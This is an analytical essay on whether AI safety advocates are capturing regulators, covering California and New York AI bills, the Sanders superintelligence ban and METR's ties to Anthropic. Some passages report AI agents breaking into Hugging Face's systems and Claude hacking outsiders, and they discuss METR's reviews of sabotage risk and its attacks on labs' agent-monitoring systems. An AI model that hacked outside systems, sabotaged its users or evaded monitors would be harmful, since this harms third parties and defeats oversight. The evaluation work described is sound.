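By 2025 Horizon's fellows had also worked in the Commerce Department and the White House. The Washington Examiner looked at their work on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and are supported by many effective altruists. In a profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon described her as "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.

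Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. National security conservatives wanted such controls anyway, so Banks may not have needed persuading. The Senate added his bill to its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final text after Nvidia lobbied against it. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

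RAND's influence on the Biden administration is easier to show. In October 2023 its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. He had an interest in saying so, but the colleagues he was speaking to would have known whether it was true. The influence did not last, since President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in 2025.

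*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the twelve groups in the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants a role in checking developers. Bak-Coleman found people and money moving among all three. He warns that the map is incomplete. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the field is more closely knit than, say, tax policy or arms control.

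Studying the fellowship's effects would require data on what offices did, because a map of friendships doesn't show whether anyone acted differently. Horizon's placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A researcher could compare the bills and letters that an office produced before, during and after a placement with those of offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one. If the offices with placements paid more attention to catastrophic risk only while they had fellows, the fellows would probably be the cause.

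### Three state bills

State legislation offers better evidence, because anyone can compare the successive drafts. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, meaning it proposes the idea and helps write and promote the bill. Three groups sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, including Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

| Bill | What advocates sought | What came out | What remained |
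|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | An ability to shut models down; a state division for frontier models; safety certificates under penalty of perjury; penalties before any harm occurred | The division; the threat of perjury; most penalties before harm | Shutdown, safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection, until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks; incident reports; whistleblower protection; independent audits from 2030 | The audits | Everything else, which Newsom signed in September 2025 |
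| RAISE Act, New York | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million; incident reports within 72 hours | The ban; nine-tenths of the maximum fines | Safety plans and 72-hour reports, with a new state office, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed into law in December 2025 |

A developer's influence is clearest in SB 1047. Anthropic sent a letter requesting several of the changes made to the bill, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he had accepted some of the company's proposals. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A governor could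 reasonably reach that view without a company's help, so the veto alone doesn't prove that industry had captured him.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. They recommended transparency, and SB 53 largely followed their recommendations. So California might have passed a similar law in 2025 even if no campaigner had asked for it, although Newsom would have had less reason to seek advice if the legislature had not passed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before he signed it.

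In New York, industry groups lobbied Governor Hochul after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, and she negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Advocates lost some of what they wanted, but the amendments also added an office to implement the Act, and its staff can ask for more powers later.

The advocates decided what the two legislatures debated and won disclosure, but they lost nearly every provision that could have delayed or stopped a release. They had much more influence than Olson would have predicted for people who claim to act for the general public, but they were far from being in control. Some of the defeated ideas have returned. Illinois will require independent audits from 2027, and in September 2026 Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen.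 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Did one resignation change the politics?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack as his reason. Five days later, 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter.

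Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence (AI more capable than people) and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct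 and that the company did not yet have a plan. About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, according to the Associated Press.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* relays Nate Soares's account that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but that at least six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with one. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence, and Mowshowitz adds that Casar became worried about extinction after reading it. If so, the clearest link between the movement and a federal bill is a published book, which is open advocacy rather than secret influence.

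Critics say these events were a campaign. In *Townhall*, Erickson points out that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that the first three accounts to promote the post belonged to people whose groups receive money from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, through a fund that directs his giving. Coxon also held a scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2022. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon was a long-standing believer whose network helped him choose when to go public. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, so he would lose from a ban. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes a similar argument about the whole summer's events, starting with the open letter.

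There is decent evidence of coordination. A newspaper exclusive like this takes planning, and the funders and campaigners are linked. But planning a resignation with a journalist is ordinary advocacy and doesn't make the warning insincere. Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon reportedly left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, which would have cost him money.

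Erickson's case has other flaws. He writes that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced his bill within days of Coxon's post, but Sanders' office announced the bill five days before the post, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. He also finds it telling that 76% of a sample of accounts that shared the post were foreign, though most users of the social network X live outside the United States. Erickson says that Anthropic's model Claude made these connections and wrote nearly all of the column.

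### What Sanders proposed and what Trump rejected

The bill, whose text appeared on 23 September, would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists further tasks, including monitoring frontier systems for dangerous abilities and overseeing the destruction of any superintelligence. A court could dissolve a company that broke the rules, and individuals could face 20 years in prison.

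*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a far stronger regulator than any state has. The regulator's reach would depend on how superintelligence is defined. The Act includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but people usually reserve the term for systems well beyond human ability. A strict official could therefore use the word "match" to ban much more than the title suggests. A board of AI experts would advise the regulator, and whoever chose its members would have a lot of say in which systems were banned.

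The movement did not unite behind the bill. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress anyway.

On 14 September, after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. It was his third rejection of new AI rules in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that he argued the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI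 companies.

Trump also promised that people would soon find out whom the critics were "working for" (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026). Other officials named effective altruism as the enemy. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes this as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they could lead to legislation. This hostility also means that a visible tie to the movement could now count against an applicant for a federal job.

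Within a few weeks that September, the movement and its allies had the attention of members of Congress, the support of leading developers' chief executives and a bill that went further than most of them wanted. But they could not get a new federal rule because the president was unwilling.

### Patients' groups and the speed of drug approvals

The best evidence on whether advocates can influence a technical agency once it exists comes from medicine. Carpenter studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review new drugs. After adjusting for many clinical factors that might make one drug easier to judge than another, he found that reviews were shorter when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money, and when the disease received more media coverage. The number of patient groups also mattered, though not in simple proportion. It did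 not seem to matter which party held Congress or the presidency. Carpenter's strict standard for proving capture would apply here too.

Carpenter's explanation is that patient groups and journalists signal to the FDA how much people care about a disease. The FDA damages its reputation if it approves a harmful drug, but also if it keeps sick people waiting, and organised patients make the delay more embarrassing. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he said that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in as a decision deadline approaches, and that the FDA has a strong incentive to avoid their criticism.

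The patients' groups pushed for speed, and so did the companies that made the drugs. The finding is evidence that advocates can influence a regulator, but not that they can beat an industry that wants the opposite. AI safety campaigners usually ask for caution, which puts them in a harder position. A patient can also tell the FDA that she will die without a drug, whereas nobody can identify the person who will survive because a model was tested for another month. The closest match to the patients' groups in AI might be people waiting for a medicine that a new model could help to discover, and they would lobby for an early release.

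Advocates can also help large companies without meaning to. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examined 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Big firms got faster approvals mainly because the FDA knew them better and favoured the earliest drugs for a disease. The study attributes the preference for early drugs to pressure from patients. Some of that pressure was not independent, because drug companies often funded the patient advocates who spoke at FDA meetings, according to POGO's *Drug Money*.

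### What would capture by the movement look like?

A regulator influenced by the movement could concentrate on extinction and neglect the harms AI already causes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might turn its attention to AI only once, and that if it focused on distant dangers then, it would not get to discrimination or fraud.

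State legislatures have so far addressed other harms from AI as well as catastrophic risk. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he signed a law on companion chatbots, and Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Covering both subjects is harder for a small agency. If an office has five technical staff and all five came from groups that study catastrophic risk, complaints about a biased hiring tool may wait a long time, even if the law covers both subjects equally.

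The other form would be delay that costs more than the risk it avoids. Suppose a pause like the one Sanders proposed lasted three years and cost Americans $200 billion a year in lost benefits, or $600 billion in total. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost $3,400 trillion. The pause would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.018 percentage points, or 1 in 5,700.

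Almost anyone who takes extinction seriously would expect a useful pause to meet that threshold, so critics worry that a regulator could use this reasoning to justify nearly any delay. But the reasoning holds only if the pause reduces the risk. It might if researchers used the three years to learn how to control advanced systems, but the danger could grow if a less careful developer abroad took the lead. An official who studied whether a pause would reduce the risk and decided on a delay would be doing her job, even if she turned out to be wrong. If she never asked because all her advisers took the answer for granted, she would be a good candidate for regulatory capture, provided that advocates had put those advisers there.

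People who expect this outcome point to staffing. Erickson predicts that an approval agency's experts would come from nonprofits funded by the same few donors, and he is probably right about many of them, because few people outside the companies know the subject. The R Street Institute adds that repeated contact with advocates can change how officials understand a new field, by making some framings of a problem seem legitimate and others marginal. R Street prefers private governance to public regulation, so this claim suits its politics, but Kwak's idea of cultural capture also supports it.

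The record supports the view that capture by the movement is implausible. The advocates lost SB 1047, accepted weaker versions of the laws they won and faced open hostility from the White House. They also disagree with each other. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes several effective altruists who reject the idea that they are a single organised bloc, and the movement has no leader. In 2023, however, Raji told Politico that the network was organised, homogeneous and much better coordinated than its rivals. A shared funder can produce considerable coordination without a leader, although it did not persuade Steinhauser to support Sanders.

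Mowshowitz, who sympathises with the movement, also defends it by arguing that if companies were behind the warnings, they would not discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and worried employees would not need to resign to speak. This is a fair answer to the charge that the warnings are marketing, but it does not rule out that advocates who sincerely believe the warnings could capture an agency on their own.

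Public opinion makes the accusation harder to sustain. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An official who responds to a fear that most voters share may be representing them, and Carpenter asks accusers to rule out innocent explanations like this one. But the pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after its rise that September. Advocates and companies will follow an agency's consultation on how long a safety test should last, but most voters probably won't.

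## Are developers and safety advocates separate interests?

Advocates and companies that respond to the same consultation sometimes ask for the same rule. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". His example was a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they object to drinking on the Sabbath, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like it because it removes their legal competitors for the day.

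The bootleggers and the Baptists never have to meet. A politician can't tell voters that he closed the liquor stores on Sunday to help bootleggers, but he can say he did it for the Sabbath. The Baptists' campaign therefore protects a trade they despise, because people who want a drink on Sunday can still buy one from a bootlegger, probably at a higher price.

The R Street Institute casts leading AI developers as the bootleggers and safety advocates as the Baptists. It calls many of the advocates sincere and accepts that companies may share their concerns. But it thinks that, whatever the motives, the advocates' warnings spare large companies the embarrassment of asking for rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves.

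R Street thinks competition gives the leading developers a reason to want such rules. It says the lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that prices for AI of a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This description seems out of date now that Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top five places on one capability index. But companies that have pulled ahead also have more to protect, so their lead doesn't show that they have stopped wanting barriers.

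The bills that R Street mentions are a bigger problem for its argument. They include proposals to let the federal government seize the assets of companies believed to be building superintelligence, and to pause data centre construction nationwide. Both would hurt the leading developers badly, so it is hard to see who would be the bootlegger, supporting the rules for profit.

### Same rule, coordination or payment?

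Critics of the alliance often conflate the claims that developers and advocates want the same rule, that they coordinate, and that one pays the other.

It is easy to show that a developer and a safety group supported the same rule, but this is weak evidence that they coordinated. For example, Encode publicly co-sponsored California's SB 53, and Anthropic publicly endorsed it. To show coordination, a critic needs evidence of meetings, shared drafts or an agreed timetable. Even coordination may not be improper, because many laws pass with the help of a coalition.

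Payment is more serious because an opinion the developer has paid for may not be independent. A senator has good reason to take advice more seriously when it comes from both a developer and a safety group than when it comes from the developer alone. But if the developer funds the group, she may have heard only the developer's view. The same problem arises when a developer pays an outside evaluator that confirms its claim that its model is safe.

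### What connects METR to Anthropic?

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, became the main test case in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published an essay in which he called on developers to slow down together and let in outside evaluators, and he named METR as a suitable one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, told the companies to stop pretending METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", Townhall reported.

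Sacks had made a broader charge a year earlier, when he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. As a venture capitalist, Sacks makes money from startups, so he has a stake in the question. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and argued that simple rules with thresholds would protect small companies. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) found the charge convenient for people who want faster development and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

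Many of the personal ties between developers and safety advocates are well documented. METR became independent of the Alignment Research Center in 2023. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, was an Anthropic trustee for a time. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of its staff came from Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026).

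Christiano had also once shared a house with Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At the time, Amodei and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky co-founded, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.5 million to Christiano's centre, where METR was getting started.

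These ties show that the founders of Anthropic, METR and the movement's largest funder knew each other well. The ties make coordination easy, but most are several years old, and none shows that METR changed a finding to help a friend.

METR's work created another tie, which its critics mention less often. In September 2023, METR published an explanation of responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and said why it found them promising. Anthropic adopted such a policy the same month. METR now reviews the risk reports Anthropic publishes, so it is partly judging a system of self-regulation that it helped design.

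### How METR answers the charge

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. Barnes once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding.

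Donors now give METR enough that it can do without that money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR does accept help in kind from developers, who give it access to their models and "significant free tokens", the units of text that they normally charge customers to process. METR uses these for its general research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Anthropic could therefore make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing this help, even if it has never paid METR.

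METR has also published a conflict-of-interest policy, which asks staff to describe any potential conflict in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider reading the description would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the whole field of evaluators should face that question. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and their inspectors got funding from charities with similar ties to the companies.

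The comparison with oil is fair about public trust, but the likely bias is different. An oil company would fund research hoping to hear that its product was harmless. Many of METR's donors support it because they think AI could be catastrophic, so they would have little reason to fund an evaluator that overlooked the danger.

### Do donors' shares make METR lenient?

METR's ban on donations covers developers' employees but does not mention developers' shareholders. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Kevin Bass (2026) argued in a post on X that money from one such shareholder puts METR in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". The post drew nearly 5 million views. Bass wrote that Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, which funds METR and much of the safety movement, so METR can't risk harming Anthropic. The same money also funds journalism about AI catastrophe,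 which Bass believes creates demand for evaluators.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the post without checking whether it was true, but collected some of the figures. Moskovitz confirmed that the shares exist, saying they were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Their value is less certain. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, so the shares were worth at most $7.7 billion at that price. Bass presents this maximum as a minimum, saying they are worth more than $7.7 billion.

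He also says the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing, which doesn't mention Anthropic by name. If none of the $10.1 billion was Anthropic stock, adding $7.7 billion would bring the total to $17.8 billion, and the shares would be 43% of it. This estimate is rough because the other investments have changed in value too, but it doesn't support his claim that the shares are most of the portfolio.

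The argument's next step, from the foundation to METR, is poorly documented. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters, although the list ends with "many others" and includes funds that pool donors' money. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, its main backer. It requires staff who investigate grants to disclose conflicts of interest, and its lawyers can recommend an independent reviewer or ask an employee to withdraw. Those rules address employees' conflicts and wouldn't remove one that came from the shares that fund the grants.

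Critics could make a better case by citing other donors, because METR itself acknowledges support from organisations tied to two early Anthropic investors. Its list includes Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by Eric Schmidt, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, although Townhall says Moskovitz did. Schmidt invested in the same round.

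The evidence for the main claims varies a great deal.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR grew out of Christiano's centre | METR | Its own announcements from 2023 |
| Developers give METR free tokens | METR | Its own admission |
| A fund tied to Tallinn has recommended grants to METR | METR and Townhall | METR confirms the grants; a partisan column describes the fund's link to Tallinn |
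| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Protos | A statement by Moskovitz |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Bass | A viral post that misreads an upper limit |
| METR depends financially on those shares | Bass | A viral post; METR's list of supporters doesn't confirm it |
| METR is "intertwined" with Anthropic | Townhall | Sacks's opinion, though records confirm several ties |

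Even if Good Ventures funds METR, METR's financial incentive to go easy on Anthropic could be tiny. In an extreme case with invented figures, a damning METR report cuts Anthropic's value by 10%, and the foundation's shares lose about $770 million. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual giving falls by about $39 million. If METR receives 1% of those gifts, it loses about $390,000 a year, which is small compared with $71 million in commitments. METR might lose far more if other donors caught it hiding a danger.

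If METR received 20% of the foundation's gifts, it would stand to lose $7.7 million a year, and the temptation would be real. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing how much each large donor gives, including through pooled funds.

Donors can also influence evaluators without threatening their budgets, by choosing which organisations to fund. A donor who owns part of Anthropic probably believes that a careful company should build advanced AI. A group that thinks nobody should build it is less likely to get that donor's money, and Anthropic is less likely to give it access. The evaluators who get access may therefore already accept the company's basic strategy. They could report every test honestly and still never ask whether the company should stop building advanced AI.

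### What has METR found at Anthropic?

METR's published reviews are better evidence of how it treats Anthropic than its list of donors is. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by undermining the people using them. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought one of the models could be doing significant "instinctual" reasoning toward bad ends without this being obvious from Anthropic's tests. It also thought the company might be overconfident about its monitoring.

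An earlier draft of that review listed 23 problems with the company's report, six of them significant. The final version lists 12, three of them significant. METR says that Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its report and answered others in conversation, and that some of the 12 are new. A useful review should lead to such fixes, but friendly pressure to drop complaints would also shorten the list. An outsider would need to compare both versions of the review with both versions of the report to tell which explains the change.

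METR was harsher in May 2026, after Anthropic had assessed the danger that its models might automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It said the models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if all 16 people in a random sample agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree.

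METR also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR attributed much of the increase to AI's own help with the research. While METR was collecting its evidence, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

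Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that he agreed with many of them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also admitted Anthropic had "redacted a lot". He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR said the redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration.

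Anthropic's control over what METR may publish seems a stronger reason for doubt than the donors' shares. METR had accepted tighter control in the past. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, some of its earlier agreements with developers required it to submit certain reports for their approval. The companies that took part in the project behind the 2026 report had no right to approve what was published.

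None of these reviews fits the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic. A critic could reply that the criticism has few consequences, since METR usually questions the company's methods and then accepts that the risk is low. The May review is a partial counterexample, because METR rejected the company's case as inadequate. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to release, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

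A deeper problem with Bass's theory is that it fits any finding METR could report, so no finding can test it. He can say that METR is protecting Anthropic's share price if it reports that a model is safe, and that it is feeding the alarm that makes Anthropic look powerful if it reports that the model is dangerous. The November finding could count for either side, because investors might welcome rapid progress just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. To make the theory testable, Bass would need to say in advance what an independent evaluator would report that METR would not.

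One possible test is to compare how METR treats different developers. If it were protecting Anthropic, it would likely demand less evidence from Anthropic than from OpenAI before agreeing that a similar risk is low. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished a three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A reader with access to the results for both companies could check whether METR described equally serious flaws in equally serious terms.

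### How much do the two camps disagree?

Public disputes between developers and safety advocates are some of the best evidence that the two groups are separate interests. Encode had sided with Anthropic over SB 53, but in autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. A draft bill the company had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a dangerous model.

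Calvin listed eight other complaints, which Mowshowitz's newsletter reproduced. One was that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy by dropping commitments to stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Another was that it had told Congress that faulty test settings best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, then retreated from that claim. A third was that it was spending heavily to speed up its own research.

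Amodei thanked Calvin for the scrutiny but disagreed with most of the criticism. According to Mowshowitz, he conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter to Congress better, and he defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility. He listed safety measures that he said had cost the company money. From February until June, Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from general release while it built protections against cyberattacks. It filters questions about biology so strictly that biologists complain and competitors cite the filters in sales pitches against it. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

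Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them. The costs make it less likely that the company is only pretending to care about safety. They don't show that the draft bill was good for the public, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

The dispute also shows that an alliance over one bill may not last until the next. Encode helped pass a state law in 2025, and a year later its ally proposed a federal law that could have overridden part of it. Other advocates had stopped trusting Anthropic well before that. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes allegations that the company tried to weaken or block strong safety rules in California, New York and the EU. In California, Anthropic did ask for changes to SB 1047, but it eventually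 leaned in favour of the bill.

OpenAI's dispute with the movement was more hostile. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed Encode and several other nonprofits in its court case with Elon Musk. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. Encode said Musk was not funding it.

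A company may reasonably ask who is funding its opponents in a lawsuit. It is harder to explain on those grounds why OpenAI also demanded messages to legislators, since these would reveal how the advocates lobbied for state laws. Whatever its motive, OpenAI would have had little reason to use a court order against groups that were working for it.

Disagreement is sharpest over whether anyone should build more powerful systems. In a debate that Albergotti quotes, the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that people inside Anthropic were genuinely worried, but thought this made matters worse. He argued that by continuing to build AI, the company "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but even he would have preferred that nobody move toward superintelligence. A law that satisfied Shapira would end Anthropic's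 main business, so it makes little sense to treat their interests as the same.

### Which rules would tell the camps apart?

On some rules, a regulator can please both the leading closed developers and most safety advocates. On others, it has to choose.

| Rule | Leading closed developers | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can easily afford them and gain credibility | Get an outside check on safety claims |
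| Duties only above a size threshold | Face the duties, but can afford them | Cover the most capable systems without a fight with every startup |
| Limits on open-weight models | Lose cheap competitors | Many fear models that nobody can recall |
| Power to halt a release | Could lose months of sales | Many want it, and some want a complete ban |
| Liability for harm | Face costs that grow with their sales | Can make developers pay for the damage they cause |
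| Openness about internal research | Give away commercial secrets | Can check the company's claims, though some fear helping others go faster |

People usually cite audits and size thresholds as evidence of a bootleggers-and-Baptists alliance. In *Townhall*, Erick Erickson argues that a federal approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic over startups. He is right only if small models have to pass the same expensive tests as large ones. Anthropic and the advocates might support the process with or without an exemption for small models, so a legislator can't infer from their support whether the process would hurt startups.

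Limits on open-weight models deserve more suspicion, because closed developers and safety advocates could agree on them even if they harm other people. A university that studies published weights, or a small business that runs a free model on its own computers, would lose access that neither camp has much reason to defend. An official who heard only from these two camps might mistake their agreement for a broad consensus.

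Liability divides the camps because its cost rises with a company's number of users. Suppose an audit costs any company $20 million a year, and an AI product seriously harms one user in a million each year, with average damages of $1 million. A developer with 100 million users can expect to pay $100 million a year in damages, while a startup with 100,000 users can expect to pay $100,000. The large developer would much rather have the audit, and the startup would rather have the liability, although a single unlucky case could still bankrupt it. Erickson observes that Amodei's essay supports audits and never mentions liability, which fits this reasoning but is weak evidence of what a company wants because it is only one essay.

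Safety advocates can also disagree about openness. Some would want Anthropic to publish everything METR learned about the company's faster progress, while others might accept McCandlish's argument that publishing the details would speed up everyone else.

The power to halt model releases is probably the clearest test of whether developers and safety advocates have separate interests. Amodei says he argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model, when few others in the industry would say so. Calvin complains that Anthropic's own draft bill would have made that power very hard to use. An agency with this power would eventually have to decide a case in which a developer wanted to release a model and safety advocates wanted it to wait.

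Suppose an agency makes ten decisions in its first two years. In eight, it imposes audits and reporting duties that both developers and safety advocates requested. In the other two, it refuses advocates' requests to delay a model, as developers wanted. Only those two decisions can indicate which camp the agency favours, because the camps agreed on the rest. Counting all ten would make the agency look almost even-handed, since developers got what they wanted ten times and advocates eight. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the agency may have had good reasons for both refusals, but an investigator should start with the files on them.

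## Whom have the American, British and European bodies served so far?

Neither the American centre nor the British institute can hold back a new model, and the use of that power would show most clearly which camp a regulator favours. They choose what to test for and what to publish, but politicians choose who runs them, so it matters which politicians appointed their leaders as well as what each camp wanted. The European AI Office is much more powerful, but it could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until August 2026.

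### The American institute under two presidents

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as its first director. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The safety movement gained a government tester, with Paul Christiano in charge of the tests, although developers could still refuse testing.

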